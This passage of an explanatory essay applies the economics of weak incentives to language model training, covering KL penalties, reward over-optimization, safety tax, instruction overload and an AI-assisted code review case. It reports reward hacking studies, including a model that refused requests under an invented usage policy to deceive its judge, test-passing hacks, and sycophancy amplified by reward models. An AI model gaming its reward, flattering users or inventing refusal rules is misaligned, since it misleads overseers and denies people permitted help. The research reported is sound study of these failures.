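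Even a model with plenty of tokens may not give a faithful record of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that the reasoning text was often a poor predictor of whether a model would be honest. Ri and colleagues let models reason for as long as they normally would and found that about 74 percent of the passages that looked like deliberation over whether to refuse came after the outcome was almost settled.

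## A language model penalized for straying from its starting behavior

The practical advice people take from the multitask model is to keep incentives weak, but it isn't obvious what a weak incentive would be for an AI system. Like the teacher who cares only about the bonus, an agent that maximizes only its reward under a hard cap on compute behaves the same if a developer multiplies the whole reward by ten. Wang and Huang's agent does move compute toward accuracy when the reward for accuracy rises, but only because its objective contains other terms that the reward can outweigh.

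Some common training methods are also insensitive to the scale of the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that rescaling their rewards probably had no effect on training, because the algorithm that updated their models adjusts for scale. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change these scores.

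In language model training, the reward usually gets its scale from a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with.

### The penalty and its solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of producing output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The standard objective is

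average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL term is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. If training could reach any set of probabilities, the best one would be

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first part doesn't depend on π. The second part is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

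In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat this objective as a contract problem. The developer who supplies the reward is the principal, the language model is the agent, the response is the outcome, and the reward is the payment. They call 1/β the reward strength. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so 1/β plays the same role as the teacher's bonus rate α. The penalty serves as the agent's cost and, like effort cost, rises at an increasing rate as the model moves further from its starting point.

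However, the developer chooses β, whereas a school doesn't choose how easily a teacher tires. The school must also compensate the teacher for effort, but a developer has no reason to mind a large KL divergence in itself. The economic case for weak incentives rests on risk and on harm to unmeasured tasks. Only the second clearly carries over to a penalized model, where the harm is to omitted attributes.

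A developer can also cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The best model then has the same exponential form, where β is now the Lagrange multiplier on the cap. If the developer multiplies the reward by ten, β also rises tenfold and the model's behavior stays the same. As with a compute cap, scaling the reward has no effect on behavior, and the developer weakens the incentive by tightening the cap.

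### How an omitted attribute responds

Suppose g(y) measures an attribute that the reward leaves out, such as accuracy. As 1/β rises, the probability of output y changes at a rate of π(y) times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Multiplying by g(y) and summing over all outputs shows that the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r among the model's current outputs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact total change in the average of g, which is the covariance of g with exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z.

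Suppose a model is equally likely to give an accurate answer (reward 0, accuracy 1) or a padded one (reward 1, accuracy 0). The covariance is −0.25. Average accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(1/β)), which falls from 0.5 at a reward strength (1/β) of 0 to 0.27 at a strength of 1 and 0.05 at a strength of 3. If the accurate answer earns the reward instead, the covariance is +0.25 and accuracy rises. The covariance would be zero if there were four equally likely answers and padding were as common among the accurate ones as among the inaccurate ones.

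| What the reward favors | Covariance at the start | Accuracy at 1/β = 0 | At 1/β = 1 | At 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, found only in the inaccurate answer | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| The accurate answer | +0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Padding, unrelated to accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When two attributes have a negative covariance, a stronger reward for one reduces the other, as it does for the teacher when the cross-partial is positive. A positive covariance makes the attributes complements. Unlike the cross-partial, which describes the agent's costs, the covariance describes the outputs the model produces, so it can change as training changes those outputs.

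The first row is displacement, and the scarce resource is probability. The probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1, so a padded answer can become more likely only if other answers become less likely. A larger budget can help when compute is scarce, but relaxing the penalty by lowering β makes accuracy fall further, because the model can move further toward padding. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves and gives the reward a scale, but it doesn't link accuracy to padding. It also preserves some of the model's starting accuracy, much as the contractor's goodwill preserved some courtesy.

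Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance result on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment varied N rather than β, but both give high-scoring outputs more weight.

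### What happens without a limit

The starting covariance predicts the direction of change only while the reward is weak. As 1/β grows without limit, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs it could originally produce. Those outputs need not be the worst or the best on the omitted attribute.

Suppose a model gives a poor answer 49 percent of the time (reward 0), a good answer 49 percent of the time (reward 1), and a flattering but wrong answer 2 percent of the time (reward 2). Only the good answer is accurate. Reward and accuracy have a positive covariance at first, so accuracy rises from 0.49 to 0.68 at a strength of 1. It peaks at 0.71 near a strength of 1.6, then falls to 0.53 at 3 and 0.14 at 5 as the flattering answer replaces the good one. If instead the poor and flattering answers are accurate and the good one is not, accuracy falls from 0.51 to 0.29 and then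 rises to 0.86.

When several outputs tie for the highest reward, the solution keeps them in their original proportions. If the reward only records whether an answer passes a test, the penalty therefore preserves the starting model's mix of honest solutions and hacks among the answers that pass. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports one setting in which this was a disadvantage. Training with little or no penalty reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points relative to that mix, but a stronger penalty (β = 0.3) removed the improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In other settings, training drove the share of hacks to 100 percent, so the original mix would have been far better.

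### Over-optimization of learned rewards

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of responses, then trained language models from the GPT-3 series to score well on the proxies. As the language models moved away from their starting behavior, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

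The gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Larger language models did not over-optimize more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

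Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. We would expect this from an idealized training run in which each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. T steps then multiply it by exp(ηTr), which is the penalty's solution with 1/β = ηT. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

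More recent models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. When these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the language models trained on their scores kept scoring higher with them while scoring worse with the gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that in experiments of this type, a fixed bias in either judge could not explain the divergence, because it would shift a curve without changing its direction.

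Adding a KL penalty with a weight between 0.001 and 0.1 did not stop the over-optimization, but even the largest of these penalties was weak. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, so a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a reward strength of 10. At that strength, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of a response with a reward one standard deviation above average, relative to an average one, by about 22,000. The sweep does not show what a much larger penalty would do.

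Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high gold scores, but they had learned to deceive the gold judge too. A model based on Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. On creative writing prompts, a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred its responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. A high gold score therefore doesn't show that a model has kept the attributes the proxy leaves out.

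In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring omitted attributes directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for satisfying the items on a rubric, a checklist written for each question. When a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) checked the items, the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, prevented this decline.

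Using the stronger checker did not prevent declines in qualities that the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link the decline to longer answers that made more claims, although their evidence is correlational. This resembles the padded answer in the first row of the table above, where the reward is accurate about what it measures but high scores tend to come with harmful side effects.

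### When staying close does not help

A small KL divergence protects an omitted attribute only if small departures can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition can fail when the reward contains heavy-tailed errors, meaning extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that the reward model overrates by 1,000. Raising that chance to 1 percent adds 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the starting model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an output overrated by a million, raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 also adds 10, but the divergence is less than 0.0002. The model can keep finding larger errors that require less divergence, so its average reward can grow without limit while almost all its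 outputs stay the same. People gain nothing and lose little, because the omitted attributes remain near their starting levels.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper bound, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Inserting the best sequence into 1 percent of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 for a reward gain of less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward.

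Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, examine proxies that track the true goal only under the starting behavior. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive much as people do. But a system optimized for average speed can raise it by having its cars block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while the cars behind them never get on. They prove a lower bound on the true improvement that depends on the proxy's improvement, its original correlation with the goal, and how far behavior has moved from the starting point. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting behavior.

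Their bound measures movement by the situations a system reaches as well as the actions it takes. It uses chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behavior more heavily than KL does. The table compares the true reward achieved with each of the two kinds of KL penalty. Higher numbers are better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Starting behavior | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on situations and actions |
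|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Equivalent |

In the glucose simulation, the proxy weighted the cost of insulin more heavily than patients' health. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps each action close to the starting behavior, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, so the usual penalty did no better than the starting behavior. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot's single answer, because there are no later steps in which small changes can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, but a developer who can't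 observe the true reward would have to guess that weight.

### How weak the incentive should be

The covariance result can be used to find the best reward strength, the counterpart of Holmstrom and Milgrom's best bonus. Suppose people value an output at r + wg, where g is the omitted attribute and w is its importance. Strengthening the reward then changes the average value of outputs at a rate of Var(r) + w·Cov(g, r). The first term is the gain on the measured attribute, and the second is a loss on the omitted one when the covariance is negative. A developer should strengthen the reward until the sum falls to zero.

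In the example with two answers, if w is less than 1, the sum is positive at every strength, so the best incentive is as strong as possible. If w is more than 1, the sum is negative at every strength, and the best incentive is zero. A moderate incentive is best when the sum changes sign as the incentive gets stronger, as it does with the rare flattering answer. The teacher's best bonus was moderate at γ = 0.5 because the teacher's effort cost rose steadily. For the penalized model, whether a moderate incentive is best depends on which outputs the reward favors as it gets stronger.

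Weak incentives also preserve the starting model's flaws. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. A user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and a penalty strength of 1, the model gives the neutral response only 23 percent of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that share to 69 percent and the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

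In Wang and colleagues' model, where rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum B, the best contract gives a reward of B to every response above a threshold and 0 to the rest. This is almost the reverse of the fixed wage, because the user's values are fully known and the reward omits nothing. Wang and colleagues rely on B to guard against omissions, since the KL divergence can't exceed a multiple of B/β.

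They also varied the strength of a reward model that guides Qwen3-8B's choice of each token. At a strength of 0.5, they saw no reward hacking. At higher strengths, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the guided responses as good as or better than unguided ones less than 40 percent of the time. Capping the reward at 2 per token prevented the decline even at higher strengths. This is direct evidence that a weaker incentive can protect qualities that a reward model misses, though the judge was another language model.

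Noise in a test score lowers the best bonus because the teacher dislikes risk. A language model has no such aversion, but a less reliable reward model still calls for a weaker incentive, because training selects outputs that the reward model overrates by mistake. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the true gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would justify only about twice the allowance. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain closely fit the predicted dependence on data.

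Developers now sometimes omit the KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. The length of training then largely determines how strong the incentive is, and the developer has to decide when to stop. The developer can't rely on the training reward for this decision, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

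Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four of their training runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger models, using the same rubrics, gave its highest scores. Stopping at the peak would have ended training near the right point with the weak checker. With the strong checker, the likelihood kept rising to the end of training, even though judges without the rubrics preferred the original model.

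## One network with many tasks, and one prompt with many instructions

A developer can relax a token cap or a KL penalty by changing a setting. Changing the size of a trained network is harder, and everything the network can do has to fit into the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model capacity, or how much a network of a given size can store and compute, is therefore another candidate for the scarce resource that links one attribute to another. Instructions may also compete for a scarce resource within a single response when a prompt contains dozens or hundreds of them.

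### Three features and two numbers

Suppose a model must reconstruct three independent features of its input but can pass along only two numbers. Each feature has a variance of 1, and the training loss adds up the squared errors with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The best linear solution stores the first two features exactly and ignores the third, for a loss of 1. Ignoring the second feature instead would give a loss of 2, and storing a blend of the second and third would give a loss above 1. One more number would reduce the loss from 1 to 0, so the shadow price of capacity is 1.

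If the developer raises the third feature's weight from 1 to 1.9, nothing changes. At 2.1, the model stores the third feature and drops the second completely. This displacement is as abrupt as the contractor's response to a one-cent bonus. If people value a feature but the loss leaves it out, its weight is zero, so the model drops it first. A model with room for three numbers could store that feature without displacing the other two, but, as with spare compute, it might still fail to do so.

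*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more general rule. Each feature can take up between zero and one dimension of the model's internal space, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Many features get either nothing or a full dimension, depending on their importance. Features share a dimension only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each. Wang and Huang's agent meets the same condition whenever it splits its compute, because each attribute has diminishing returns.

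### When translation tasks interfered

In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022), Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues looked for this kind of competition in networks that translate between English and up to 15 other languages. They compared a model trained on one language pair with a model of the same size trained on several, and measured the relative difference in test loss. They called the effect interference when the other languages made translation worse and synergy when the other languages improved it.

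The models had 11, 44, 176 or 704 million parameters. When English–Spanish made up 15 million of 75 million training sentence pairs, interference was severe in the two smallest models and absent at 176 million, and the 704 million model showed clear synergy. Adding more data in other languages made the two smallest models worse at Spanish, but the larger models could benefit. With 3.8 million Spanish examples and 32 times as much other data, the largest model's loss was over 10 percent lower than that of a model trained on Spanish alone.

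Once Spanish had plenty of data, the number of other languages and their similarity to Spanish hardly mattered. The amount of data relative to the model's size mattered much more. A 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish examples behaved much like a 44-million-parameter model with a quarter as many examples, as one would expect if parameters were scarce.

Shaham and colleagues also varied something close to incentive strength, a setting called temperature (T). Each language's share of training is proportional to its amount of data raised to the power 1/T. Czech had about 330 times as much data as Gujarati, so the model trained on about 330 Czech examples for each Gujarati one at T = 1, but only about 3 at T = 5. In the two smaller models, raising T usually helped languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. In the two larger models, a T of 1 or 2 was often better for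 both groups than the usual 5.

This is displacement in the small models, and most of it disappeared in a larger network. Training time may have been scarce as well as capacity, since training ran for at most 100,000 steps and more Gujarati examples meant fewer Czech ones. Current language models are far larger than any of these networks, but developers also train them on far more data, so their size alone doesn't show whether capacity is scarce.

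### Three ways to lose a skill

Training a network on one skill can weaken another, even if the network has the capacity for both. A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can show how. Skill A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and skill B is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) do both perfectly.

Suppose the model has already learned A, with weights (1, 0), and the developer then trains it only on B. Gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, lowers both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but the training has partly overwritten what it learned for A, and its answer on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

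If the developer trains on both skills together, the model ends up at (1, −1). The updates can conflict, because a step that improves B lowers w₁ and a step that improves A raises it again. These conflicts slow the training and can leave both skills incomplete if it ends early, but here they do no lasting harm. Of these cases, only a model with just the first weight involves scarcity in the economists' sense, because it can't learn both skills when A requires w₁ = 1 and B requires w₁ = 0.

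A larger network would fix the shortage of capacity, while longer training or a better mix of data would help with conflicting updates. To prevent overwriting, the developer can keep training the model on A or limit what training on B can change. For example, freezing w₁ and training only w₂ on B moves the model directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

### What safety training costs

When safety training makes a model worse at other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. The size of the drop doesn't show what caused it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the first comprehensive study of the tax found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and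 general question answering.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large losses in accuracy in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, adjusting every parameter. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains longer reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

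| Model and safety data | GPQA accuracy, before → after (%) | Harmful answers, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1, DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| s1.1, SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled, SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.6 | 50.7 → 42.1 |
| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.9 | 29.5 → 1.2 |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5 → 30.5 |

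s1.1's average score on GPQA and two sets of math problems fell 7 points with SafeChain and 31 points with DirectRefusal. With DirectRefusal, it scored 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent that the Qwen model had scored before any reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer. If reasoning and safety were competing for a scarce resource, the loss in reasoning should have made the model somewhat safer. The earlier reasoning training had also raised the rate of harmful answers, from 16.7 percent in the Qwen model to between 29.5 and 60.4 percent. Each stage of training harmed the ability it left out, as overwriting would.

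DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to stop reasoning early, which would hurt them on math. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. The length of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

Other experiments found little or no loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also trained reasoning models to refuse harmful questions, but with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Across several model sizes, the models became safe and their reasoning stayed close to the original. Even rank-one corrections were enough, which for a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of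 25 million. The developer can add the correction into the original weights without making the network larger, so the network evidently had room for both abilities.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic alignment data to pretraining text to complement later safety training, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models wrote their own safety examples, which gave favorable trade-offs between safety and reasoning in two model families. This fits a conjecture by Huang and colleagues that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own output. SafeChain came from a larger DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered the score of the DeepSeek model in the table by only 1 point, but it also improved that model's safety less than s1.1's.

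The remedies for larger losses also suggest that capacity is seldom the cause. Some researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Others average the weights from before and after safety training, which recovers part of the loss without adding parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the success of averaging as evidence that the tax behaves like forgetting.

The same review gives mixed evidence on scale. In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. In another, the loss on a language test didn't depend on size. A shortage of capacity would produce a loss that shrinks with scale, but Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models show that size alone doesn't prevent a loss. *aiXamine* (2026) compared different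 sizes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found that the training approach mattered more than size, although the smallest models may have lacked the capacity to learn complex safety behavior.

In the multitask model's terms, an overwritten ability is neglected, because nothing in the new objective protects it. It can still look displaced, since more training on the new task may weaken it further. Changing only the strength of the training therefore can't distinguish neglect from displacement. That also requires changing the size of the network or finding a way to train the same network without losing the old ability.

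### Hundreds of instructions in one prompt

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, with each word counting as one instruction. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, with five random lists at each length. A program checked for the exact words. With 500 instructions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed 69 percent of them.

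The strongest reasoning models kept nearly perfect accuracy up to 150 instructions or more before they declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest dropped quickly and then leveled off at 7 to 15 percent.

If a model missed each word with some fixed probability, the percentage of words it included would stay flat as the list grew, and the number included would rise in proportion to the list's length. The table converts some of the reported percentages into word counts.

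| Model | Included of 50 | Of 100 | Of 250 | Of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27 | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 95 | 185 | 245 |
| o3, high effort | 50 | 98 | 245 | 314 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 98 | 212 | 345 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the listed words in its report whether the list had 50 or 500. This looks like a fixed capacity, where each extra word takes the place of another, but the limit may have been the length of the report rather than anything inside the network. Haiku took 9 to 12 seconds at each of these list lengths, so its reports probably grew little. The o3 model took 26 seconds with 10 words and 220 seconds with 250, and it missed only about 5 of the 250.

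The score counts words from the list and omits coherence, although the prompt asks for a professional report. Jaroslawicz and colleagues had another model rate coherence and found little or no decline in every model except o3 and o4-mini. At 500 instructions, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Grok-3 wrote about as little but stayed coherent.

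*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in programming. As the number of style rules in a task rose to six, models followed the full set less often, but the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. In both experiments, then, extra instructions interfered with one another more than with the main task.

The IFScale limits soon went out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of the test. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, first reproduced the original curves with three of the older models. Newer models then scored 100 percent with 500 required words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000,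 while GPT-5.5 held 99 percent up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

In some failures at these lengths, the scarce resource was output tokens, and losing track of instructions had little to do with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the task was impractical within its response limits.

Mixed rules are harder to follow than lists of words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, exact openings and endings, and numbers of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all.

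### Competition or accumulated errors

A model may rarely follow all 80 rules in a prompt even if the rules don't compete. If it follows each rule with probability p and its errors are independent, it follows all k rules with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.95 and k = 80, this is less than 2 percent. Harada and colleagues therefore report the success rate for individual instructions separately from the rate for whole prompts. If errors only accumulated, adding instructions would lower the rate for whole prompts but not the rate for individual instructions. Both rates fell in their experiments, which used only compatible instructions.

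*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested the two explanations on 15 models, using prompts with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. Models followed a rule about 72 percent of the time when it appeared alone, and each added rule multiplied that rate by 0.922. With eight rules, models followed any given rule 41 percent of the time and all eight 5.7 percent of the time.

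Vasileva then checked whether failures on different rules tended to occur together. Within each model, the correlation between failures averaged only 0.067. The strongest correlations were between rules that depended on the same feature of the text, such as two rules about the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulated errors, not from interference between pairs of rules.

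That conclusion holds for pairs, but it doesn't rule out a shared resource. If a model divided a fixed amount of attention evenly among its instructions, each would get less as the list grew, yet failures within a response could still be independent. The decline from 72 to 41 percent fits this pattern. Vasileva also suggests that a finite resource is involved, because compliance fell fastest for rules that need continuous tracking, such as limits on word length. Compliance with a rule to include a given word held up well, which may help explain why GPT-5.5 could include 99 percent of 5,000 words but followed only 80 percent of Vasileva's rules.

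Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, attribute more of the failures to conflicts between instructions. They gave three models up to 20 instructions from a pool of 22. The share of instructions followed fell from about 96 percent with one instruction to between 20 and 60 percent with twenty. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together, and about 12 percent of the rest failed together more often than expected from their separate success rates. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, a strict data format, which made it break four other instructions, including one that required a heading.

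The two findings differ partly because Vasileva screened out incompatible rules, while Anand and Chattaraj deliberately did not. If one rule requires JSON and another requires a heading, no single response can satisfy both, however large the model's network. Adding compatible rules also reduces the number of acceptable responses, which could lower the success rate for each rule even if the model has enough capacity.

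Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping a set of compatible rules fixed and changing one possible resource at a time. Some of Vasileva's comparisons come close to this. With a larger output budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on whole prompts fell below half at five rules instead of three, so tokens were part of the limit. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. Llama 3.1 followed 44.6 percent of the rules with 70 billion parameters and 46.4 percent with 405 billion, so having almost six times as many parameters helped very little.

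As with token caps, a direct test for displacement would put more weight on one rule and check whether the model follows the others less well. These benchmarks score every rule equally, so they can't show whether this happens.

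## A firm that doubled its code output with AI

Token budgets, probability and model capacity are limits on the AI system or its training. The people who work with the system also have limited time, and if the AI helps them produce more, they may have less time to check each piece. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company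 did not cap tokens, so a compute budget was not the constraint.

The target applied to the engineers, not the AI. In the multitask model, the agent is the engineers together with their tools, and the measured task is merging pull requests. Careful review, maintainability and security are attributes the target omits.

### How much of the increase came from AI

The developers who adopted AI first were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. If everyone had responded to the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests, the subtraction would remove the resulting increase.

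Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 12 percent to adopting AI, rising to about 46 percent at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from an increase among all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of that increase AI caused. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

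The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell, so the staff did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applying these shares to the growth in pull requests gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

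| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |

Human reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests, but this number grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful review.

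Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its pull requests through careful human review.

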